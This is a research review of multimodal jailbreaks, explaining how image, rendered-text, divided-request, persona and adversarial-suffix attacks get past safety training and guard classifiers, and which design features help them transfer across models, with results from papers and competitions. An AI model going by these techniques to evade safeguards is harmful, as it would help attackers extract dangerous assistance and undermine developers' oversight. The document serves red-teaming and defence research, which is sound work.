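# Design principles shared by multimodal jailbreak attacks that succeed across models

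## What is a multimodal jailbreak, and what does it mean for one to work across models?

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images, audio or video as input as well as text. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to help anyway. A multimodal jailbreak does this with an image, a sound or a video, usually alongside some text.

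Most multimodal jailbreaks work on one model and fail on others. The few that transfer matter more, because an attacker can develop them on a model that anyone can download and then try them on a commercial one. The usual view is that these few share certain design features. Testing that view requires knowing how a model processes images, what obstacles an attacker faces, and what it means for an attack to transfer.

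### How a model takes in an image

Most image-reading models have three parts, a design that Wang, Wang and Ding (2026) call typical in *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models*. A vision encoder turns the picture into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent its content. A small network called a projector converts these into vectors of the size that the language model uses for pieces of text. The language model then processes the image and text vectors together as one sequence and writes an answer. For example, the open model documented in *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) uses Qwen3 as its language model, and its projector joins the vectors of every four neighbouring patches of the picture and passes them through two layers.

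*Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (2026) contrasts this kind of assembly with "native" models, which learn images and text together and may have no separate encoder. In *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, An, Lu and colleagues (2026) find that designs with a vision encoder are still dominant for image understanding, and they give Chameleon as an example of a model that puts everything into one shared space from the start. The line between the two types is unclear, since Wang and colleagues treat Qwen2.5-VL as a projector model while An and colleagues list it as native. Two multimodal models can have similar language models but quite different encoders, so a jailbreak that depends on how one encoder responds to pixels may fail on the other model.

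The projector also does not translate a picture into words. Across 13 models, Wang and colleagues found that the vectors leaving the projector overlapped with the text vectors about as much as random vectors can. The image and text vectors became similar only after passing through the language model's own layers, and that similarity was partly an artefact. Replacing the image vectors with noise lowered accuracy by 38 to 50 percentage points but barely changed the standard similarity scores. So a picture of a word does not reach the language model as that word, and a habit of refusing, learned mostly from text, may not extend to the same content in a picture.

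### Where the safeguards sit

In safety training, developers fine-tune a model, often with human ratings of its answers, until it declines harmful requests. They can also add separate models called guard classifiers. An input classifier checks the request, and an output classifier checks the answer before the user gets it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes this basic arrangement. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) has a more detailed list of six stages, which also includes rewriting the user's prompt and intervening while the model generates its answer.

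Commercial systems combine several of these. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that picks out messages about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and sends them to a slower reasoning model, which can block the response. For higher-risk uses, further classifiers monitor the model's internal activations and pause the answer midway if it seems to be becoming harmful. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes classifiers that judge an answer together with the conversation that led to it, to defend against answers that hide their content. Developers combine safeguards because each one has limits, a strategy the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls defence-in-depth.

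An attack developed on a downloaded model has usually faced only safety training, but on a commercial service it may also have to pass two or three classifiers. If it fails there, the cause may be a difference between the models or a classifier that caught it, and the failure alone doesn't show which. Tests also differ in whether they include these safeguards. OpenAI runs the jailbreak tests in the card's robustness section on the model alone, without its production safeguards, whereas outside testers who go through a provider's interface face whatever safeguards the provider has put there.

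### Success, transfer and universality

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) defined a jailbreak attack as submitting a modified version of a request that the model should refuse, in the hope of getting an on-topic answer to the original. Later work still uses this definition. They sorted the results into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, and did not score whether the answers were accurate or useful.

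The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge (a person or, more often, another model) counts as successful. For N attempts,

ASR = (J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N) / N,

where J is 1 if the judge finds that response harmful and on topic, and 0 otherwise. The figure therefore depends on the judge as well as on the attack.

An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model other than the surrogate, the model on which the attacker developed it. *Pushing the Limits of Safety* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a practical example, the ATLAS Challenge 2025 competition. In the opening phase, teams had full access to two open models. In the final phase, the organisers set new and harder requests and added a third model whose internals the teams could not inspect. The score was the average success rate over all three models.

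The team in third place after the opening phase, with 94.17, scored 66.67 in the final phase. A team would get that score by succeeding every time on the two familiar models and never on the new one. Other splits give the same average, and the requests had also changed, so this is only a hint that the team's attacks failed on the new model. The winner's score of 93.56 is more informative. Even with a perfect record on the two familiar models, a plain average that high requires a success rate of about 81% on the third, so attacks on multimodal models can carry over, at least to one more model.

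A universal jailbreak works for many different harmful requests, but it need not transfer to other models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the safety organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) count a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. In July 2026 they tested 1,500 jailbreaks, mostly text, on four flagship models. Of the 500 that an expert had assembled by hand, 385 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the 1,500 was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Hundreds of attacks were thus universal on one model but not on another.

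"Works across models" is itself ambiguous, and people use it for three different findings:

- **The same file works.** Someone sends an identical image and text to a second model, and it succeeds again. ATLAS scored this, since each entry was a fixed set of image-text pairs.
- **The same template works with small edits.** The layout and the wording stay, and the attacker adjusts a detail or two for each model.
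- **The same strategy works when rebuilt.** Only the idea carries over, and the attacker makes a new image and a new text for each model.

A developer can block a known file fairly easily, and a template with somewhat more effort. A strategy is harder to block because it has no fixed form to recognise. Timm and colleagues write, "What transfers is the underlying mechanism." They expected providers to have patched publicly circulating jailbreaks, so they built their collection by writing new versions of the same ideas.

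The claim that a jailbreak strategy transfers across models is nearly impossible to refute, because a skilled person with enough attempts on each model will get many strategies to work somewhere. Part of the credit then belongs to the person, and that part can be large. In the FAR.AI test on Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's jailbreaks were universal, compared with about 6% of 1,000 random combinations of techniques from the same set. A fair test of whether a strategy transfers would have to apply the same effort to every model and every rival strategy.

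### Four kinds of image attack, and why safety training misses them

Image attacks fall into four broad kinds, though many combine them. In a gradient-optimised image, an algorithm with access to a model's internals has adjusted the pixels until the model complies. Such images usually fail on other models, and *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) tries to explain why. Text rendered in an image moves some or all of the prompt's wording into the picture, where the model has to read it. A context image shows a setting or an object that makes the written request look different than it would alone. A divided request puts part of the meaning in the image and part in the text, so that neither is plainly harmful until the model combines them. Ying and colleagues report that leading entries in ATLAS spread the attack across image and text.

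Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for why jailbreaks get past safety training in text models, and most later writing on jailbreaks starts from them.

The first explanation is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and these aims can conflict. An attacker can write a request so that refusing it would mean disobeying an instruction the model has been strongly trained to follow. In one test, instructions that ruled out the usual forms of refusal led GPT-4 to give help it would otherwise have declined. With those instructions reversed and the rest of the prompt unchanged, it gave no forbidden help on any request in the set. A setting that makes a harmful request look legitimate, such as a question from a student, exploits the same conflict.

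Mismatched generalisation arises because a model learns its abilities from a much larger and more varied body of text than developers use for its safety training. The model can therefore understand some inputs that resemble nothing in its safety training. Wei and colleagues showed this with requests in a text encoding that large models had picked up during pretraining. GPT-4 could decode and answer them, presumably because nobody had trained it to refuse requests in that form. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends the idea to combinations of techniques. It hypothesises that techniques a model resists one at a time may succeed together because the mixture is less like anything in its safety training.

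Images fit this second explanation well. Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, point out that once a model can process pictures, its safety training has to cover them too. They add a third weakness, lack of robustness, for areas where safety training exists but is too sparse to withstand small perturbations. Gradient-optimised images seem to exploit this weakness, while text rendered in an image seems closer to mismatched generalisation. If this is right, rendered text should transfer between models more readily, because safety training that is sparse in one model need not be sparse in the same area in another, whereas many models should share the gap between what they can read and what they have been trained to refuse.

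Wei and colleagues built attacks on their two principles that succeeded on over 96% of the harmful requests they tried, including all 32 from the developers' own safety testing. They argued that making models bigger would not help, since a bigger model has more abilities for safety training to miss, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Recent results suggest that developers can at least narrow the gap between a model's abilities and its safety training. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 6% to 59% of the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak set, depending on the topic, while GPT-6 Astra refused 91% to 98%. The comparison favors Astra because attacker models produced the prompts specifically to break earlier GPT models. But half the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied none of Astra's training data, so training on attacks from the same source does not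 fully explain Astra's robustness.

### Three hypotheses

Attacks that succeed across models supposedly share readable content, a specialised subject, and a changed form that keeps the meaning. There is a plausible reason for each feature to help, and each leads to a prediction that could prove false.

Readable content means words, diagrams or scenes that a person could also understand. Developers build every capable model to understand such content, so an attack that relies on it uses an ability the next model will also have, while pixel noise relies on the quirks of one network. If this is right, a readable attack should lose less of its success on a new model than a pixel noise attack that does equally well on the surrogate.

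Safety training and classifiers may also cover crude requests much better than technical ones whose danger only an expert would recognise. If all developers' safeguards have this gap, the same attack should transfer better with a technical request than with an obviously harmful one.

Changing a request's form while keeping its meaning should help an attack when the model can still recover the request and the safeguard reacts mainly to its surface. A disguise that a weaker model cannot decode will fail on that model, however poor its safeguards are, and a classifier that recovers the meaning itself should stop the attack on any model.

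Listing the features that successful attacks share cannot settle any of this, because failed attacks may share them too, and an attack with one of the three often has the other two. Findings about text attacks also don't automatically apply to multimodal ones. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) covers 20 models, a large sample for a study of transfer, but all of them take only text.

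## Why do images optimised against one model usually fail on another?

The prediction about readable content depends on pixel noise transferring badly. Until 2024 there were good reasons to expect it to transfer well. A slightly altered photo that fools one image classifier will often fool others, and in 2023 researchers found that text strings optimised on open models also jailbroke GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard. A gradient-optimised image aimed at a multimodal model resembled both of these attacks, so it seemed likely to transfer too.

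### More than 40 models and very little transfer

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between more than 40 open models, 18 of which they had built, in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They adjusted an image until the attacked model became likely to give harmful and useful answers to a whole set of prompts. Then they showed it to the other models and used Claude 3 Opus to score the answers.

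The team attacked 30 models one at a time, most of them from Prismatic, a family of several dozen models that combine different encoders, language models and training data. They varied the vision encoder, the language model, whether it had gone through safety training, the starting image and the set of prompts. Every image jailbroke the model it was optimised against, and safety-trained models took no longer to jailbreak than the others. The images had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same encoder or language model as the attacked model.

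Attacking several models at once helps attacks on image classifiers transfer, so the team tried the same approach with three groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group on prompts not used in the optimisation, but it jailbroke no model outside the group. Surprisingly, optimising against eight models took about as many steps as optimising against one.

Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that these images fail to transfer because the optimiser has too many possible images to choose from. They roughly estimate that the optimised text strings of 2023 had at most about 10^100 possible forms, while a 512 by 512 pixel image has nearly 10^2,000,000. If they are right, a huge number of images will jailbreak any given model, or any given set of eight, and the optimiser can stop at one that works for reasons specific to those models.

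Only two settings gave partial transfer, and both involved near-copies of the attacked model. In one, four models started from the same encoder, language model and random projector, and differed only in how much extra data they learned from. An image built on the model with the least data raised the scores of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. In the other setting, the team attacked a model after one epoch (one pass through its training data) and tried the image on later snapshots of the same model. The effect faded with further training, and after three epochs the score was about 40%, not far above the roughly 30% the model scored with no attack.

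Another pair of models looked just as similar, but the image did not transfer between them at all. The team built both from identical parts. They trained one model's projector and language model together from the start, and trained the other's projector alone for a while before training both. They pointed out that training the projector alone first amounts to starting with a different projector, and concluded that the way image vectors enter the language model plays a critical role in transfer.

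They also optimised an image against eight of these close relatives at once. The image worked almost as well on a ninth as one optimised directly against it, unless the ninth was the model with the separately trained projector. So images can transfer between models that are similar enough, though the team had no precise definition of "similar enough". They did not claim that transferable images are impossible, and said that a different optimisation method might have changed the findings.

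### Two models that compute the same thing in different coordinates

Gupta and colleagues propose what the similarity must consist of in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* (2026, first released in October 2025). They distinguish changes to a model's input from changes to its representation, the list of numbers the model computes from the input. Their argument starts with two models that behave identically.

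Model A turns an input x into a representation φ(x), a list of H numbers, and scores it:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

Here w is a fixed list of H weights, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. Let a high score mean that the model complies with a request. To get model B, rotate A's representation. B's representation is Q⁻¹φ(x) and its weights are Qᵀw, where Q is a rotation of H-dimensional space (strictly an orthogonal matrix, so reflections count as well). The two rotations cancel:

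(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

B therefore gives the same score as A for every input, although any single coordinate means something different inside each model.

If an attacker changes the input from x to x + d, both models' scores become f(x + d), because A and B agree on all inputs. The attack therefore transfers exactly, whatever Q is.

Now suppose the attacker adds a list of numbers δ directly to the representation. A's score rises by w · δ. The same δ added to B's representation raises B's score by (Qᵀw) · δ, which equals w · (Qδ). For a given length ε, the most effective δ points along w and raises A's score by ε|w|. On B it gives ε(w · Qw)/|w|. Dividing B's gain by A's gives the transfer ratio:

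R = (w · Qw) / |w|²

R is the cosine of the angle between w and its rotated copy. If Q leaves w unchanged, R is 1 and the whole effect carries over. If Q turns w through a right angle, R is 0 and none of it does. If R is negative, the attack pushes B towards refusing.

When two developers train models separately, nothing obliges them to end up with the same coordinates, so Gupta and colleagues treat Q as a random rotation. R then behaves like one coordinate of a random arrow of length 1 in H dimensions. Its average is 0, its variance is 1/H, and:

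average |R| ≈ √(2 / (πH))

P(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−(H − 1)t² / 2)

When H = 4096, the size of the representation in several language models with seven or eight billion parameters, the average |R| is √(2 / 12,868), or about 0.012. An attack that raises A's score by 100 points therefore changes B's by a little over one point on average, and half the time it lowers B's score. For B's score to change by a tenth as much as A's, |R| must reach 0.1. The exponent is then 4095 × 0.01 / 2, or about 20.5, so the probability of this is at most about 2.6 × 10⁻⁹.

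The derivation is heavily simplified. Real models do not score a request with one weighted sum, and no two of them are exact rotations of each other, as the team acknowledges. Models with a common ancestor also differ by much less than a random rotation. This fits Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that an image kept part of its effect on near-copies of a model and lost more of it as training continued.

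### Tests on classifiers, language models and multimodal models

Gupta and colleagues tested the distinction on ten image classifiers. Their attacks on the internal representation did as well against the attacked classifier as ordinary pixel attacks. The representation attacks did not transfer to other classifiers, although pixel attacks are known to.

For language models, the team used soft prompts, which are lists of vectors placed before a written request. The model processes these vectors as it would words, but they match no words in its vocabulary. The soft prompts jailbroke the models they were built on but failed on independently developed models with the same vector size. Even on the attacked model, their success varied a lot between random starts, which the team lists as a limitation of the result.

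They then made 13 versions of one small Llama 3 model by fine-tuning it on three datasets and saving it at several points. Soft prompts did transfer between these versions, and many worked as well on another version as on the original target.

The similarity measurements from that experiment fit the derivation well. The average cosine between two models' representations of the same text was above 0.9 for siblings and below 0.05 for independent models. Centred kernel alignment, another common measure, compares how each model arranges a set of texts relative to one another, and rotating the representations does not change it. Siblings scored above 0.99 on it, but some independent pairs scored at or near that level, while others scored around 0.4. Two independent models can thus organise text in almost the same way but use unrelated coordinates, as models A and B do. Cosine is therefore the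 measure to use for predicting transfer, rather than centred kernel alignment.

In the last test, the team optimised text attacks on two multimodal models and tried them on 14 others, where success ranged from 0% to 100%. So text attacks can transfer between multimodal models when images optimised in a similar way cannot. In the derivation, an input attack transfers perfectly because A and B compute the same function. Real models don't, so attacking the input makes transfer possible but doesn't guarantee it.

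### Is an image an input or a representation?

One objection is that the derivation implies jailbreak images should transfer as readily as text, since pixels are also input.

Gupta and colleagues attribute the failure to how images reach the language model. An image passes through a projector that each developer trained separately. Because pixel values can vary almost continuously, an attacker can adjust them to move the resulting vectors in nearly any direction, but within coordinates specific to that projector. On this view, a gradient-optimised image is a soft prompt supplied through the image input. With text, an attacker can choose only from a fixed vocabulary of vectors for pieces of words, which capable models have learned to use in similar ways because they trained on similar text. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* likewise argues that shared representations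 of meaning let attacks transfer between models.

Their evidence comes partly from comparing models at successive stages of processing. After the projector, no two multimodal models represented the same 100 test images in similar ways, but models that shared a language model represented them similarly again by its final layer. The team got stronger evidence by optimising the vectors that the projector outputs instead of the pixels, using only the language model. These attacks did transfer. An attacker who can only submit pictures through a chat window could not do this, so the result is not a threat in itself, but it does place the obstacle at the projector. Schaeffer and colleagues' pair of models with identical parts but differently trained projectors also supports this, as does Wang and colleagues' finding that the projector does not turn a picture into words.

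This explanation is weaker for native models, which may have no projector of this kind. Image jailbreaks also transferred poorly between versions of Chameleon, which puts images and text in one shared space. Gupta and colleagues hypothesise that the image representations there differ enough to block transfer, but they tested only models with a separate projector.

Another possible explanation, besides geometry, is that images give the optimiser too much freedom. If so, restricting the image should restore transfer even when the models' coordinates stay unrelated. If the coordinates are the problem, aligning them should restore transfer even when the attacker can still optimise a continuous input freely. The fine-tuned Llama models are an example of the latter, since soft prompts are as unconstrained as images. The two explanations can both be right, because an attacker with unlimited freedom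 will tend to find something specific to the model at hand, and unrelated coordinates keep it from working on other models.

Gupta and colleagues call the mismatch between projectors a natural defence, but it may not last. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, models converge on the same internal representations as they grow. If that held for images, attacks that fail today might start to work on larger models. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, found that no linear map aligns existing vision and language representations. They attribute the mismatch to the data itself and expect it to persist at any scale. This is only mildly reassuring, because they compared vision with language, whereas transfer depends on whether one model's image vectors match another's. Two large models could represent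 images in the same way even if neither aligns them with language.

### Recent attacks that do transfer

Three recent papers report optimised images that work on models other than the surrogate, and each paper's results need to be compared with how the target model behaves without an attack.

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes UltraBreak, which optimises one image to work on many requests. The method discourages fragile pixel detail and rewards any answer with the right meaning. The image was optimised on Qwen2-VL-7B alone, but on five other open models it succeeded on 52% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set. Without the attack, those models complied with 6%. This transfer of a single universal image is a clear exception to what Schaeffer and colleagues found.

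On commercial models the gain was smaller. UltraBreak's success rate averaged 32.26% on GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. These models answered 20% of the requests without any attack, so the attack added about 12 points. All three are small, cheap models, and the team had removed the most harmful requests from that test.

Cui and colleagues tested their attack with parts removed. LLaVA-v1.6 complied with 91% of the AdvBench requests when given the attack's wording and no image, so its results are little help in judging the effect of images and are best left out. On the other three open models, the wording alone worked on about 4% of requests. An image optimised without the constraints worked on about 13%, although it reached 63% on the surrogate model it was optimised against. The full method worked on about 46%. Cui and colleagues thus reproduced the usual failure to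 transfer, then removed much of it by constraining the optimiser, as Schaeffer and colleagues had guessed might be possible.

Letter-like shapes appear in the constrained images, whereas the unconstrained ones resemble noise. The team argues that these shapes act as cues that many models share, because developers train most of them to read text in pictures. This argument rests mainly on how the images look, and a shape can resemble a letter without any model reading it as one. Transfer also generally fell as the target grew from 3 to 32 billion parameters, which is a reason not to extrapolate to flagship models.

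*FORCE* (Lin, Paren and colleagues, 2025; CVPR 2026) reduces an attack's dependence on features that only the source model responds to. Its analysis of ordinary attacks gives fairly direct evidence that they rely on quirks of that model. Shifting the source model's weights by as little as 0.0002 could make a working image fail. The attacks were also most fragile in the model's early layers. At layer 31, an attack still worked after the team replaced 40% of its features with those of a normal picture, but at layer 11 it failed unless it kept more than 90% of its own. The longer the optimisation ran, the more the attack depended on fine pixel detail that carries little meaning.

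Correcting for this helped a little. Lin and colleagues allowed up to 100 different images per request. On three open models with separate projectors, success rates ranged from 28% to 92%, with an average relative gain of 12% over the standard method. On GPT-5, successes went from 0 or 1 in 100 to between 1 and 3, depending on the set of requests. Part of that gain may be noise in the judging. The supplement to *FORCE* gives an example of a GPT-5 jailbreak in which the model offers harm-reduction advice about cannabis edibles and starts by telling the user to check that the drug is legal where they live. Lin and colleagues concede that the method is not yet a practical attack on commercial models.

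A comparison in the same supplement fits poorly with Gupta and colleagues' argument. Lin and colleagues ran an optimised text attack against the same five open models. Text did better than images on two of them, LLaVA-v1.6 (74% against 69%) and Llama 3.2 Vision (13% against 2%). Images did better on the other three, InstructBLIP (92% against 53%), Idefics3 (64% against 34%) and Qwen2.5-VL (11% against 5%). If optimised text transferred between models and optimised images didn't, text should have done better on all five. The images had some advantages, though, because the attacker could make new ones for every request, while Schaeffer and colleagues used one image for all of them, and 100 tries will find weak spots that a single try would miss. The comparison also has no figure for the same requests with an ordinary picture, so it's unclear how much of the 92% was due to the optimised image.

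*Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest success rates on recent commercial models. The attack searches a connected region of effective images, using small models to predict how each target will respond. In September and October 2026, its images succeeded on 41.94% of requests to GPT-5.6 and 47.05% to Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 17.25% and 19.71% for FigStep, an older attack that puts the request into the picture as text.

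It is doubtful that this counts as transfer, because the small predictors learn from each target's own responses to earlier jailbreak images, so the attacker has already queried the target during development. Zhang and colleagues measured the predictors' contribution by removing them one at a time in a test on two open targets. Without the predictor of refusals, success fell from 70% to 39% on InternVL3.5 and from 79% to 56% on Gemma 3. Without the predictor of harmful answers, it fell to about 55% on both. Neither removal reduced success on the source model. Much of the cross-model success thus came from information about the targets. An attacker who can't see a model's internals can still learn something about them by querying it, which is one way around the problem of unrelated coordinates, although the provider could notice the queries.

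The figures for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also have no baseline without an attack, and some of the requests are mild. Two of the three highest rates on GPT-5.6 were for financial advice (60%) and legal opinion (56%), while illegal activity reached 21%. Cui and colleagues dropped financial, legal and health questions from one of their test sets because models may differ on whether answering them is harmful. But plain text requests succeeded only about 5% of the time on the three open models, so the judge was probably not very lenient.

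The result hardest to reconcile with the geometric account is one that Zhang and colleagues report only for comparison. They ran FORCE on Qwen3-VL-8B, with no predictors and no knowledge of the target models, and the attack succeeded on 66% of requests on InternVL3.5 and 75% on Gemma 3. All three models come from different developers. The right control would be an ordinary picture sent with the same words, but they report only the success rate for plain text.

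Even if that figure holds up, it doesn't contradict the derivation, which rules out transfer for changes made in one model's private coordinates but allows any amount of transfer for input changes that two models process alike. The figure does cast doubt on the broader claim that pixel changes always fall into the private category. UltraBreak and FORCE both improved transfer by steering the optimiser away from detail that only the surrogate responded to, so they look more like evidence for the quirks explanation than against it. A counterexample would be an image that transferred well even though the vectors it produced in the two models were unrelated, but none of the three papers reports whether the vectors were related.

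## Does content that people can read transfer better?

The optimised images that did transfer came from methods that stopped the optimiser from relying on details only the surrogate model responded to. An attacker can avoid such details entirely by using only words, diagrams or a recognisable scene. The argument is that models learn similar meanings because developers train them on overlapping human writing and pictures. An attack that works through meaning should therefore depend less on any one model's internals.

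This argument is about what models understand, but people usually state its conclusion in terms of what humans can read. The two mostly go together because models learn from material that people made, but some recent experiments separate the two.

### Similar models tend to fall for the same prompts

The best evidence for the argument comes from text models. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (the June 2025 version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*), Angell, Brinkmann and He applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests. They ran each of the 10,329 resulting prompts ten times on each of 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, which had between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. A judge model scored each of the roughly two million answers from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. A prompt's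 strength on a model is its average score over the ten answers, and the prompt succeeds if at least one answer scores 0.5 or higher.

The team also needed a measure of how alike two models are. They gave each model 10,000 harmless instructions, recorded its internal representation of each one, and listed the 100 other instructions that the model placed closest to it. Two models are similar if their lists agree:

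similarity = (neighbour links on both models' lists) / (neighbour links on either model's list)

The measure depends only on which items are neighbours, so rotating a model's representations doesn't change it, as with centred kernel alignment. A measure with this property was a poor guide to whether soft prompts transfer, but an attack that works through meaning should only need both models to put the same things close together, not to have matching coordinates.

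For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues calculated how well a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. The prediction was never poor for very similar models. Some dissimilar pairs also shared weaknesses, so similarity helps but isn't required. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the prediction improved fairly steadily with similarity, but that group has only six models, three of them 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. In a talk to a research group, Angell (2026) called the correlation across all the models loose. The calculation also covers only which prompts do better than others, so prompts can have the same order of strength on both models even if most of them fail on the target.

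Shared training may explain part of the pattern, since models from the same family were the most similar and may also share training data and safety training. Someone at the talk pointed out that a model would have nearly the same representations before and after refusal training, yet would refuse different things.

To test whether similarity causes transfer, the team deliberately made models more alike. They trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless instructions, in three pairs that each combined models from different families, and never used the second model's answers to harmful requests. In the pair that changed most, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning the two models shared about 59 of each instruction's 100 nearest neighbours, up from about 44. In all three pairs, prompts that were strong on the imitator then succeeded more often on the model it had imitated.

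However, imitation may pass on refusals as well as make models more similar. One well-known persona prompt scored almost 0.9 on Qwen-2.5 7B, but after that model had learned to imitate Llama 3.1 8B, which resists the prompt, it began to refuse as well. If an imitator picks up the other model's refusals, the prompts that still work on it will tend to be those that work on both, so measured transfer rises even if no prompt has improved. New attacks optimised on the imitators also transferred better, but the same effect could explain some of that.

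That persona prompt also shows that readability doesn't guarantee transfer. Anyone can read it, but Angell reports that it works very well on only three to six of the 20 models.

Readable strategies transferred better overall. Prompts that set up a persona transferred far more often than prompts that hid the request in a cipher. The team attributes this to natural language using what the models share, whereas ciphers depend on the quirks of individual models. Angell's talk suggests a simpler explanation for some of the failures, which is that a model may not understand an over-disguised request and so gives harmless advice about something related. If so, ciphers transfer badly partly because some models can't read them, whether or not people can.

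Failures of this kind are easy to miscount. In the team's own tests, weaker judges often counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a jailbreak, even with nothing harmful in it, and so greatly overstated transfer. Such judges would count an attack that merely confuses two models as a success on both. Testing each prompt only once can instead understate transfer, because nearly one prompt in five got both the lowest and the highest possible score among its ten answers.

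### Two competitions

Two competitions in spring 2025 let skilled attackers choose how to attack multimodal models. Their choices are some evidence of what works.

The security company Gray Swan ran its Visual Vulnerabilities Challenge against six models from 19 March to 20 April. Croft's *Picture Perfect Jailbreaks* reports 14,448 confirmed jailbreaks in 193,309 turns (single messages to a model), a success rate of about 7.5%. This understates how often a determined attempt works, because an attempt often takes several messages. Participants made 41,233 submissions, and 35% of those succeeded, but this is probably too high an estimate because people tend to submit what they think has worked.

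Attacks succeeded on about 5.2% of turns against the most resistant model and just over 9.4% against the least resistant. This narrow spread could mean that all six models share some weaknesses, or that participants adapted to each model until something worked. Croft also describes participants who reused a handful of templates and swapped in a new image for each goal. The champion achieved every goal with small changes to a single template, which makes that template close to universal across goals. It is harder to tell whether it transferred between models, because Croft gives no results for each template on each model.

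Part of the contest also required readable pictures. One goal was to get a street address from a photo of a skyline, where the picture is the subject of the request and doesn't disguise anything. The reviewers struggled with optical illusions because they had to decide whether a model that misjudged a length had made a safety error or only a geometric one.

ATLAS 2025 drew 86 teams, and the best 20 advanced to the final phase. The team that led the first phase with 96.95 scored 66.22 in the final, which put it ninth. The eventual winner went from 66.67 to 93.56. Ying and colleagues give scores in both phases for 18 teams, and 13 of these did worse in the final, including all of the first phase's top five.

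The fall doesn't measure transfer alone, because the organisers introduced the harder requests and the hidden model at the same time, and teams revised their attacks between phases. To isolate transfer, the organisers would have needed to run the first-phase entries unchanged on the hidden model.

The winning team improved after a weak first phase, which it blamed on relying too much on words inside the picture, because the models understood these less well than typed words. People could presumably read the words easily, so the models' reading ability was what limited the attack.

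In the opening phase, the teams could inspect the internals of both target models, which is ideal for making gradient-optimised images. Yet the approach that Ying and colleagues call prevailing used diagrams that anyone can read. The teams may have preferred readable content because it transfers, or because it is quick to make and easy to fix when it fails. Neither competition compared readable entries with unreadable ones of similar quality, so their results cannot show which reason mattered.

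### Unreadable text can transfer too

Text does not have to be readable to transfer. An optimiser can add a short string of nonsense to a harmful request, and *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) starts from the observation that such suffixes often work on models and requests they were never optimised for. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* found that optimised text can also transfer between multimodal models.

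The suffix study looked for what predicts success, using the refusal direction, a direction in a model's internal representations associated with refusing. Three things mattered: how strongly the request alone activates that direction, how far the suffix pushes the representation away from it, and how much the suffix shifts the representation in other directions. Similarity in meaning between two requests predicted transfer only weakly. A suffix therefore seems to work without meaning much. It could still transfer because each model has learned some internal signal for refusing, and the same string can happen to weaken that signal in several models.

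Readable attacks may do the same thing in a different way. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery extracted the internal change that one class of jailbreaks produces and used it to weaken other classes with quite different meanings. They suggest that diverse jailbreaks may exploit a common mechanism. Angell is less sure, and thinks persona prompts may work through a different mechanism than suffixes.

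*Reading Between the Pixels*, a Cisco study by Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), tested 1,000 adversarial prompts on four recent multimodal models with the provider's guardrails off. The prompts came from a public 2024 dataset, so nobody could have optimised them on the newer models in the test. The table compares the attack success rates of the typed prompts, in percent, by the method that produced them.

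| Method | Can a person read it? | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | The request, but not the suffix | 76.4 | 59.4 | 95.6 | 71.6 |
| Rewriting by another model | Yes | 71.2 | 51.2 | 84.0 | 58.4 |
| Automatically varied templates | Yes | 50.0 | 24.2 | 67.7 | 33.9 |
| Other jailbreak prompts | Yes | 10.1 | 42.8 | 82.8 | 39.3 |

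Prompts with an unreadable suffix did best on all four models. The comparison is imperfect because each method was tested on its own set of requests, and there are no figures for those requests without an attack. Some may have been mild enough to get an answer anyway. The judge was also lenient. In Cisco's blog post on the study, Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues explain that any information that could help the harmful purpose counted as success. Still, these results don't suggest that an attack has to be readable throughout.

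In a suffix attack, the request stays in plain words, and only the suffix that stops the model from refusing is gibberish. These results show that the suffix doesn't need to mean anything to a person, but the model may still need to understand the request.

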